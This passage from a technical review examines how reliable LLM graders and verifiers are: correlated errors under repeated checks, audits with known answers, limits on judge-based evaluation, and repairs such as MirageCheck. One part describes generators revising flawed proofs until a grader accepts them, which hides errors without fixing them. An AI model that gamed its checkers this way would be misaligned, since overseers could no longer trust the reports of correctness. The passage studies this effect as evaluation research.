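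The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they combined 12 verdicts and used specialised prompts, while the larger models used ordinary single prompts. It is still good evidence that a developer can get reliable grading from a small model by running more checks. However, a balanced accuracy of 85.2% leaves a substantial number of errors. If the error rate is the same for correct and flawed proofs, about 15% of flawed proofs pass.

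### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the graders to do. To reject a proof, a grader needs to find only one serious flaw. To score it, the grader must also judge how much of the problem remains unsolved, and Dang and colleagues argue that a grader that cannot solve the problem cannot know this. They therefore advise against using scores to measure progress.

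Scores can be useful when the grader has a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues had graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. ProofGrader, which had both, chose proofs that human experts gave an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for proofs chosen by a grader that could only call a proof correct or incorrect. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3's scores were much less useful for choosing proofs.

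Reference solutions cannot explain all the differences, since GPT-5 and the small models with combined prompts did well without them. The source of the flawed proofs may matter more. The favourable studies tested graders on finished proofs that nobody had revised to satisfy those graders. In Huang and Yang's pipeline, the generator revised each proof in response to the grader's objections, so every wrong proof in the final output was one the grader had failed to reject.

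Suppose a generator solves 20 of 100 problems on its first attempt, and the grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones. It accepts 18 correct proofs and 12 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted proofs are correct. If the generator then keeps revising the rejected proofs until the grader accepts them, the worst case is that revision hides the flaws without fixing any. The grader eventually accepts all 100 proofs, but only 20 are correct. Real revision fixes some flaws, so more than 20 should be correct, but we can't predict how many more from the grader's accuracy on first attempts.

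Dang and colleagues hypothesize that this is why their graders failed. One could test this directly by giving the same grader two flawed proofs for each problem, one fresh and one revised in response to its feedback, and comparing how often it accepts each kind. The test would now need harder problems to reach the limits of the leading models. On the 30 problems where Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own had scored 17.6% of the points, Dang's pipeline scored 87.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem.

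## What overlapping errors do to repeated checking

Huang and Yang's pipeline accepted a proof only after it had passed five checks in a row. If a wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing each check and the checks err independently, only 0.24% of wrong answers pass all five. That figure is far too low if wrong answers that pass the first check also tend to pass the others. Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s.

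### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, safer through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected safety gain depended on the versions failing independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs usually won't fail independently, even if the programmers never speak to each other. Write θ for the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

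chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term, which requires every input to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

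The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on about one input in 5,000 on average. Almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, while the hardest cause a tenth of the programs to fail. By the formula, two such programs fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones would. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. Adding programs can even make the vote worse, because on an input where 60% of programs fail, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so these figures are only illustrations.

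Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, including two on which eight programs failed. Their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases if failures were independent.

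About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones. They caution that their result comes from one small program and does not mean voting is useless.

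*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

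Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program.

### An answer that must pass every check

Developers who run a verifier repeatedly often require every check to accept the answer, instead of taking a majority vote. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) works out what this achieves if the checks err independently. Each check an answer passes multiplies its odds of being right (the ratio of right to wrong answers) by the share of right answers the verifier accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts all right answers and 30% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by about 3.3 each time, so wrong answers soon become extremely rare among those that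 pass every check.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops the assumption that repeated checks err independently. Some wrong answers are harder to catch than others, so each has its own chance of passing a check, just as inputs vary in difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

Let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are right, and suppose for now that right answers always pass. A wrong answer with passing chance α passes *k* checks with probability α<sup>*k*</sup>. Write *m<sub>k</sub>* for the average of α<sup>*k*</sup> over all the generator's wrong answers, which is the share of them that pass all *k* checks. The accepted answers then consist of a share *p* that are right and a share (1 − *p*) × *m<sub>k</sub>* that are wrong. The reliability, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right, is:

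reliability = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m<sub>k</sub>*)

If every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, this gives Aksu's result. If the chances differ but have the same average, more errors survive repeated checks, because the early checks mostly remove the errors that are easy to catch. Suppose half of 1,000 wrong answers pass a check 10% of the time and the other half pass 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. The first check leaves 50 of the easy errors and 250 of the hard ones. The second check lets through 130 of those 300, or 43%. Almost all the remaining errors are hard ones, so each later check lets through nearly half.

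Han measures how much passing chances differ by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

correlation = variance of α / (*a* × (1 − *a*)), where *a* is the average of α

The correlation is 0 if all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, and 1 if each one either always passes or never does. In Han's main example, half of the answers are right, the average false acceptance rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.3. The chances of passing follow a beta distribution, which is standard for quantities between 0 and 1. The second column of the table, derived from Han's formulas, shows how the surviving errors become harder to catch.

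| Check | Share of remaining errors that pass this check | Share of all errors that have passed every check so far | Reliability | Reliability if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2nd | 51% | 15.3% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3rd | 62% | 9.5% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5th | 74% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10th | 86% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The two predictions agree for a single check, so a developer who measures only the verifier's false acceptance rate cannot tell which one applies. After five checks, the true share of wrong answers among those accepted is 20 times the share predicted under independence, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. Reaching a reliability of 99.9% would take six checks with independent errors, but about 65 with overlapping errors. Kohli's effective number of judges describes a similar loss for panels that vote.

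### Errors that always pass

In Han's main example, reliability keeps rising slowly towards 100% because every error has some chance of being caught. If the verifier can never catch certain errors, reliability has a ceiling. Suppose 10% of the wrong answers always pass. Then *m<sub>k</sub>* never falls below 0.1, and if half the answers are right, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. On harder problems, where the generator is right only 20% of the time, the ceiling is 71%.

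Adding more verifiers does not increase the maximum share of errors that checking can catch if they all miss the same errors. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives the same limit for a group of critics.

The average false acceptance rate and the correlation are not enough to show whether reliability has a ceiling. Suppose 11.4% of errors always pass and the rest pass each check 21% of the time. The average is still 30% and the correlation 0.3, so reliability after one and two checks matches the table. But reliability is only 89.7% after five checks, and it never reaches 90%. A developer who fitted the beta distribution to the first two checks would expect 98.2% after ten.

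### When further checks do harm

Real verifiers also reject some right answers, and these rejections add up over repeated checks. Suppose half of the answers are right and each check accepts a right answer 90% of the time, while 10% of wrong answers pass every check and the rest always fail. After one check, 90% of the accepted answers are right. A second check removes no more wrong answers, but it rejects a tenth of the remaining right ones. After ten checks, only 78% of the accepted answers are right.

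To include false rejections in the formula, write *n<sub>k</sub>* for the share of right answers that pass all *k* checks:

reliability = *p* × *n<sub>k</sub>* / (*p* × *n<sub>k</sub>* + (1 − *p*) × *m<sub>k</sub>*)

Another check helps only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining errors are. Han gives an example with the same errors as before and a verifier that accepts right answers 67% of the time on average, though the rate varies somewhat between answers.

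| Number of checks | Right answers that pass them all | Wrong answers that pass them all | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining right answers and 74.2% of the remaining errors, so it barely helps. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the remaining right answers and 77.7% of the remaining errors, so it makes the accepted answers less reliable, as does every later check. If the checks were independent, reliability would be close to 100% after 20 checks.

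This verifier is better than chance on average, so more checks would be guaranteed to help if its errors were independent. When errors overlap, the long-run effect of repeated checking depends on whether answers that are almost certain to pass are more common among the right answers or the wrong ones.

False rejections can reduce reliability even if the generator keeps trying until an answer passes, because each new attempt comes from the same mix of right and wrong answers and faces the same checks. Han suggests that they only add attempts, but *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of retrying, and false rejections do reduce reliability in its formula. In Han's example, the generator would need about nine attempts per accepted answer with five checks and about 119 with 20 checks, and the result with 20 checks would be less reliable.

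### Repeated checks by real models

Han tested the theory only on simulated data. With 4,000 simulated answers and eight verdicts on each, the method accurately predicted reliability for up to 25 checks. But the simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so the result shows that the estimation works without showing that real models behave this way. The correlation of 0.3 is also an illustrative value rather than a measured one.

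The main assumption is that every check of a given answer has the same chance of accepting it, regardless of the other verdicts. This is plausible when a developer runs one model many times with the same prompt. It does not hold for a panel of different models, because a wrong answer may be likely to pass one model's check and unlikely to pass another's. It also fails if a later check has access to the earlier verdicts.

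Experiments on mathematical proofs suggest that repeated checks catch more errors but still miss many. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any check found a flaw. They used the 1,000 proofs that Luong and colleagues collected, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. A single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the flawed ones. With up to seven checks per proof, it accepted 85% of the correct proofs and 18% of the flawed ones. The later checks each concentrated on part of the proof, so the improvement did not come from repetition alone.

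Some of the apparent false rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two rejections were unwarranted. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections were unwarranted. Repeated checking is therefore more likely to do harm with a weak verifier.

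Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues counted how many known errors a model found across several runs combined (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, 2026). On competition problems, eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight runs still missed about 40% of the known errors.

The clearest sign of a ceiling comes from 16 machine-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of them. Further runs added almost nothing, although a second run would have raised the share to 79% if every error had the same chance of being found in each run. With only 24 errors, the estimate is rough. The share of errors missed also differs from the false acceptance rate, because finding one error is enough to reject a proof.

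None of these experiments tests Han's formula directly. A direct test would use problems with known answers, such as programming tasks with thorough test suites, and collect both right and wrong answers from the generator. The verifier would judge each answer perhaps 50 times. Researchers could estimate the correlation from the first few verdicts, predict how many right and wrong answers would pass 10 or 20 checks, and compare the prediction with the remaining verdicts.

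Such a test would need an unusually accurate answer key, because any right answers mismarked as wrong would make up a growing share of the apparent errors that survive repeated checks. Suppose the key marks 1,000 answers as wrong, but 20 of them are actually right and pass every check. In Han's main example, about 18 of the 980 real errors would survive ten checks. More than half of the surviving apparent errors would therefore be right answers, and the mistakes in the key would look like a blind spot in the verifier.

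## Finding where a grader stops being reliable

A developer who uses a verifier on new work sees only the problems, answers and verdicts, and has to decide from those where to stop trusting the verifier.

### What agreement can show

Suppose five verifiers all accept the same 100 answers. Either the answers are all right, or all five verifiers missed the same errors. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which is true.

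Disagreement is more useful because when one verifier accepts an answer and another rejects it, one of them is wrong. Two verifiers that disagree on 30 of 100 answers have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning in an alarm that needs no answer key. The alarm goes off when no possible answer key would let all the verifiers meet a chosen standard. It cannot identify which verifier is at fault, and it does not go off when all the verifiers make the same mistake, so agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

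Consistent errors are common even in recent models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and financial reports, then repeated each question in altered forms, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. When a model's original answer was wrong, it gave the same answer to all or nearly all of the versions 60% of the time. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain.

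A second model would not have removed all of these errors either. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both got 282 wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 45. Some of that excess comes from questions that are hard for any model. The models in this study were answering questions, not grading answers, but a verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem again will repeat its own consistent mistakes.

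### An audit with known answers

To find errors that all the verifiers share, a developer needs problems that resemble the real work and have trusted answers. The developer has the generator attempt these problems, then runs the verifier on the results exactly as in normal use, with the answers hidden.

The wrong answers should be ones the generator gave naturally. Han's method for measuring correlation requires this, because a verifier can be excellent at catching planted errors, or another model's errors, and still miss those of the generator it works with.

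The next step is to group the problems into bands by difficulty, for instance by the average pass rate of several models, and calculate the false acceptance rate for each band. An overall rate can hide the difficulty at which the verifier stops being reliable. If a verifier accepts 10% of 800 wrong answers to easy problems and 80% of 200 wrong answers to hard ones, its overall rate is 24%.

The number of wrong answers needed in each band depends on the margin of error. For a false acceptance rate *f* and a margin *m*, at 95% confidence, it is:

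number of wrong answers = 1.96² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *m*²

The number of wrong answers needed is largest when *f* is 50%. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 wrong answers per band, which comes to 1,925 for five bands. A margin of 10 points requires only 97 per band, which may be enough for a first look.

Whether a measured rate is acceptable depends on how often the generator is right in that band. As before, write *a* for the generator's accuracy and *t* for the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. If the developer wants a share *R* of the accepted answers to be right, then:

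highest acceptable false acceptance rate = *at*(1 − *R*) / ((1 − *a*)*R*)

The table assumes that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and that the developer wants 90% of accepted answers to be right. The last column assumes one attempt per problem.

| Generator's accuracy in the band | Highest acceptable false acceptance rate | Problems needed to collect 385 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3,850 |
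| 60% | 15% | 963 |
| 40% | 6.7% | 642 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 482 |

The boundary is the first difficulty band, from easy to hard, where the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than the acceptable limit. The limits for hard problems are stricter than the table shows, because verifiers accept a smaller share of the right answers to those problems.

A margin of 5 points is too wide to test a limit of 2.5%. For such low rates, it is simpler to count how many wrong answers the verifier rejects in a row. A verifier that accepts 2.5% of wrong answers would reject 119 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 119 straight rejections are good evidence that the true rate is lower. If the verifier accepts even one, the developer needs a larger sample.

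All these numbers assume that each wrong answer comes from a different problem. Several wrong answers to one problem carry less information than the same number spread across problems, because the verifier tends to treat them alike. With five per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts on them, the required number of wrong answers grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, from 385 to 847. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had 5,300 results on only 394 questions, so Ding checked the margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single results.

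An expert should also recheck the answers that the verifier accepted but the key marks wrong, since the key will be wrong in some cases.

### Signals that need no answer key

Trusted answers are hard to get, but several signals that are easier to get can help a developer guess where a grader stops being reliable. These signals can give reason to doubt an answer, but none is enough to establish that an answer is safe to accept.

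The verifier's own pass rate would be an obvious signal of its reliability, but measuring it requires an answer key. A common substitute is to have the verifier solve the problem many times and see how often it gives the same answer. Ding tested how well this substitute works, using data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course who had models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family answer each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

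The more consistent a model was, the more likely its most common answer was to be right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 repeated its most common answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results. Of those answers, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% across all the GPQA results, so high consistency made hardly any difference. At the same level of consistency, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 36% of the time, so a cutoff that suits one model may not suit another.

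Checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly may be a less useful way to find errors in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent errors, which a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts at a question. As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but consistent errors did not. A detector based on consistency was good at telling inconsistent errors from right answers. But it ranked a consistent error as more suspicious than a right answer only 36% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result follows almost by definition, since consistent errors show no variation to detect.

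Zhou and colleagues used variation between answers to estimate the difficulty of a problem instead. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer each problem eight times. If a share *p<sub>j</sub>* of the *K* attempts give answer *j*, the estimated difficulty is:

difficulty = −(sum of *p<sub>j</sub>* log *p<sub>j</sub>*) / log *K*

The score is 0 if all eight answers are the same and 1 if they are all different. If four attempts give one answer, two give another and the last two each give a different answer, the score is 0.58. When Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by this score instead of by true pass rates, they found the same trends in how verifiers behaved.

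A developer can therefore use the score to sort problems into bands, but it will misplace some of them. If the small model makes the same mistake on a problem every time, the problem looks easy. Problems far beyond the small model may all score close to 1, in which case the score could not separate the hard ones from the hardest. On a question with four options, the score cannot exceed 0.67, so multiple-choice and open questions need separate scales. The score also does not work directly for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare.

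Another signal is disagreement with an unrelated model, which can expose errors that a single model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. These were open-ended questions about trivia and science, which models can get wrong in many different ways. The finance results are less encouraging, and Ding also found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. How much a second model helps therefore depends on the pair of models and the subject. Disagreement can also be a false alarm if the second model is wrong.

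Finally, the developer can run the same verifier several times on one answer to see whether its verdict changes. If a wrong answer has a 50% chance of passing each check, five runs will give mixed verdicts 94% of the time. If it has a 95% chance, they will do so only 23% of the time, and if it always passes, they never will. Repeated runs are therefore least likely to reveal the errors that pass most often, which are the ones that do the most damage.

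These signals are most useful for deciding which answers an expert should look at first. The expert should also check a random sample of the answers that raised no doubts, because the shared errors are among them. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to measure how many consistent answers are wrong before relying on consistency in a new field.

### Two verdicts on each known error

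An audit can also show how much repeated checks would help, at the cost of running the verifier one more time on each wrong answer. Write *a* for the share of all the verdicts that accept, and *b* for the share of wrong answers that pass both times. Han shows that the correlation between verdicts is then:

correlation = (*b* − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

Suppose a verifier grades the same 1,000 wrong answers twice and accepts 30% each time. If its errors were independent between runs, about 90 answers would pass both times. If 153 pass both times, the correlation between runs is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3. If the same 300 pass both times, the correlation is 1 and the second run adds nothing. With 385 wrong answers instead of 1,000, the margin of error on the correlation is about ±0.1.

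In a simulation with 4,000 wrong answers and a true correlation of 0.30, Han's method gave an estimate of 0.274 with two verdicts per answer and estimates very close to 0.30 with three or more. He suggests running more checks if the correlation is low and using a different kind of verifier instead if it is high.

Finding out whether some errors always pass takes many more verdicts per error than estimating the correlation. Han compared two simulated verifiers. With one, 10% of the errors always passed, and with the other, those same errors had a 97% chance of passing each check. After five verdicts per error, the results looked almost the same, because an error with a 97% chance of passing gets through all five checks 86% of the time. After 50 verdicts per error, the difference was clear, because such an error gets through all 50 only 22% of the time. A developer with a fixed budget should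 therefore test many errors a few times to estimate the correlation, but test fewer errors many times to look for ones that always pass.

### How many trusted labels verdicts can replace

The acceptable false acceptance rate in a band depends on the generator's accuracy there, and measuring that accuracy also takes trusted labels. A developer could try to avoid most of this labeling by having a judge model label thousands of answers and then correcting for its bias. The usual method, called prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts over all the answers, measures the judge's average error on a small set with trusted labels, and subtracts that error.

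Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on any such correction. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, correcting the judge's bias reduces the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts the judge provides. The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts mark each answer as simply right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the correction method is itself unbiased.

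The number of trusted labels saved depends on the correlation *r* between the verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the share of trusted labels still needed is 1 − *r*². The theorem follows because *r*² cannot exceed one half under these conditions, so at least half of the labels are still needed.

A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model it grades cannot replace most of the labels, because its verdicts are too ambiguous. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100. Even if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, its 10 mistakes are rejections of right answers, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

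In that best case, the developer still needs 56% of the trusted labels. A judge that catches only five of the 10 wrong answers and rejects five right ones is also 90% accurate, but the developer then needs 80% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any level of agreement short of 100%, there are cases where the judge's verdicts save no trusted labels. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge can stand in for experts.

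On hard problems, the generator may be right only 20% of the time, so a judge that is right at least half the time is more accurate than the generator. The theorem as stated no longer applies, but the same argument works with right and wrong answers swapped. In this example, a judge that is right no more than 80% of the time still saves at most half of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies. In nearly every case, the judge could save less than half of the labels, even when it was somewhat better than the model it judged. The main exception was when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

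Newer methods accept a small bias in return for less random error, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate three numbers together: the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the share of right answers that it rejects. They use the labelled answers to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rejection rates, then look for the best fit to all the data within those ranges.

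The ranges matter because batches with different shares of wrong answers can produce the same rejection rate. Suppose a verifier rejects 30% of a large batch, and it normally rejects 10% of right answers. If it rejects 70% of wrong answers, a third of the batch is wrong. If it rejects only 50%, half of the batch is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the verifier's error rates.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. Applying it separately to answers grouped by the judge's confidence brought the reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few trusted labels. A 30% reduction is about what 43% more labels would achieve, so the method is useful but still needs trusted labels.

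If the ranges are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data will not correct it. In the example, a developer might assume from easier problems that the verifier rejects 60% to 80% of wrong answers. If the true figure is 50%, half of the answers in the batch are wrong, but the developer would estimate that only 29% to 40% are.

### From solved problems to unsolved ones

The problems people most want a verifier for often have no known answers, so developers have to extrapolate from problems that do. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed verifiers for 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, by using 500 very hard questions with known answers from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. As models improved, their accuracy at judging answers to the test questions rose faster than their accuracy at answering them.

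The results carried over to 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers, but with so few questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 50% is about 18 points. Accuracy is also a generous measure, because most answers to such hard questions are wrong and a verifier can score well by rejecting nearly all of them. The researchers warn that these verifiers are often wrong, and use them only to screen answers before people review them.

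Unanswered questions also differ from answered ones in ways that affect the verifier. The researchers chose questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years, and kept only those where a model rated GPT-4o's attempt as probably wrong. Questions with published answers are easier on average, and some of those answers may be in the verifier's training data.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulated judging work beyond a verifier's ability by having fairly weak models check solutions to hard mathematics problems without seeing the known solutions. Each verifier voted many times on each solution, and the researchers set the number of votes needed for rejection so that each verifier rejected at most 5% of correct solutions. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that still passed.

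| Verifier | Putnam competition problems | *Hard2Verify* competition problems | Research problems (FirstProof-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 17% | 57% |

A developer who had tested these verifiers only on *Hard2Verify* would have expected far fewer errors to pass on research problems than did. Results on the Putnam problems would have predicted the research results well for one verifier but poorly for the other. Adding votes did not solve the problem, because the share of wrong solutions rejected eventually stopped rising. The researchers set the voting thresholds using the same problems on which they report results, so thresholds set on other problems could do worse.

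Even a correct forecast of the false acceptance rate does not show how many accepted solutions will be right, because right answers may be much rarer among unsolved problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts examined 700 conjectures listed as open. They classed 13 as addressed, and for eight of those the solution was already in the literature. If 20 of 1,000 proposed solutions were right, a verifier that performed as gpt-oss-120b did on the research problems would accept 19 right solutions and about 628 wrong ones. An expert would have to read about 34 accepted solutions for each right one.

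A developer can test the extrapolation before relying on it by setting aside the hardest band of solved problems, predicting the grader's false acceptance rate on that band from its rates on the easier bands, and comparing the prediction with the measured rate. A poor prediction is a clear sign that the extrapolation is unreliable, but even an accurate one gives only limited reassurance, because the unsolved problems may be harder than those in the band set aside.

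Another test is to store the verifier's verdicts on unsolved problems and score them as the problems are solved. The easier problems will probably be solved first, so the early scores are likely to overstate the verifier's reliability.

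## Checks that bring in new information

Running a verifier again often adds little because it works from the same problem and knowledge each time. A verifier from another model family may have different knowledge, but model families also share many errors. Any repair should therefore be judged by whether it adds information the generator had not already used. That information could be a closer observation, a contradiction, the known answer to a related problem or the result of running a program.

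### A question that separates two answers

The repair that Jin and colleagues propose for medical images, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout but gives it a narrower task. Suppose a model has looked at a chest scan, answered "pneumonia", and then accepted that answer as its own verifier. MirageCheck now takes four steps, each in a new conversation:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says "fluid around the lung".
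2. The model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as whether the white area has a smooth, curved upper edge.
3. The model sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. The model reads the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. It does not know which answer came first.

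The acceptance stands only if the last step picks the original answer. Answers that the verifier had already rejected stay rejected.

The second answer determines what the model looks for, but it does not count as a vote. The random order matters because a verifier may accept whatever it is asked to check. Jin and colleagues took yes-or-no questions on which Phi-4, a small model, had accepted one answer, and then proposed the opposite answer. Phi-4 accepted that answer too in 63 of 68 cases.

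The table compares MirageCheck with a plain check and the best competing method, in which the model describes the relevant findings before it receives the proposed answer. The figures are averages over six models and five datasets, and the false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
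| Plain check | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Findings described first | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers is 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best competing method (19.4 points lower in another set of averages in the paper). But it also rejects about twice as many right answers as a plain check. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 answers were right, a plain check with these error rates would raise the share of right answers among those accepted to 63%. MirageCheck would raise it to 68%, but would discard 21 right answers instead of 11.

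MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy, so it did more than make the verifier stricter. Rejecting accepted answers at random lowers the balanced accuracy of any verifier that is better than chance. The improvement also doesn't come mainly from answering the question twice. On one dataset, rejecting an answer whenever a second attempt disagreed with it lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%.

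The method needs about nine model calls per answer. Jin and colleagues also used nine calls for a majority vote of plain checks, which accepted far more wrong answers. That comparison is weak because they ran the model at its least random setting, where repeated checks give nearly the same verdict.

MirageCheck did not help on the dataset of expert-level medical questions, where its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for a plain check. Looking more closely at an image helps little when the model lacks the medical knowledge to interpret it.

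A smaller experiment tested whether any extra fact helps, or only a relevant one. Five models judged statements about whether a marked box was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when told the box's position along the irrelevant axis, and 57% when told its position along the relevant axis. The relevant position is enough to judge the statement without the image, so the models often failed to use the information they were given.

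### Proving a claim and its negation

In mathematics, a check can look for a contradiction. Dang and colleagues built this into the pipeline described earlier, in which copies of one model write and grade proofs. When no proof gets full marks from three separate gradings, the model picks up to three claims that the best attempts depend on. It states each claim and its negation as standalone problems. Fresh copies of the model, which have not seen the original proof, then try to prove both.

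If the grader gives full marks to a proof of the claim but not to a proof of its negation, the claim goes on a list of established results for the next round of attempts. If only the negation gets full marks, the negation goes on the list instead, and the generator receives feedback that its approach was wrong. If both proofs or neither get full marks, the claim stays unsettled.

Trying to prove the negation of a claim can reveal an error that rereading the proof would not. Suppose a proof relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The claim looks convincing because it holds for every *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, and one counterexample is enough to disprove it. A claim and its negation also cannot both be true, so a grader that accepts proofs of both has made a mistake.

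With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55% on the 30 hard olympiad problems. Without this step, it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as much computation on each problem as the full pipeline spent on its hardest one. Chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap, because the margin of error from ten runs with a cheaper model implies a spread of only about 5 points between runs. Two full runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro together cost $1,226, or about $41 per problem for both runs.

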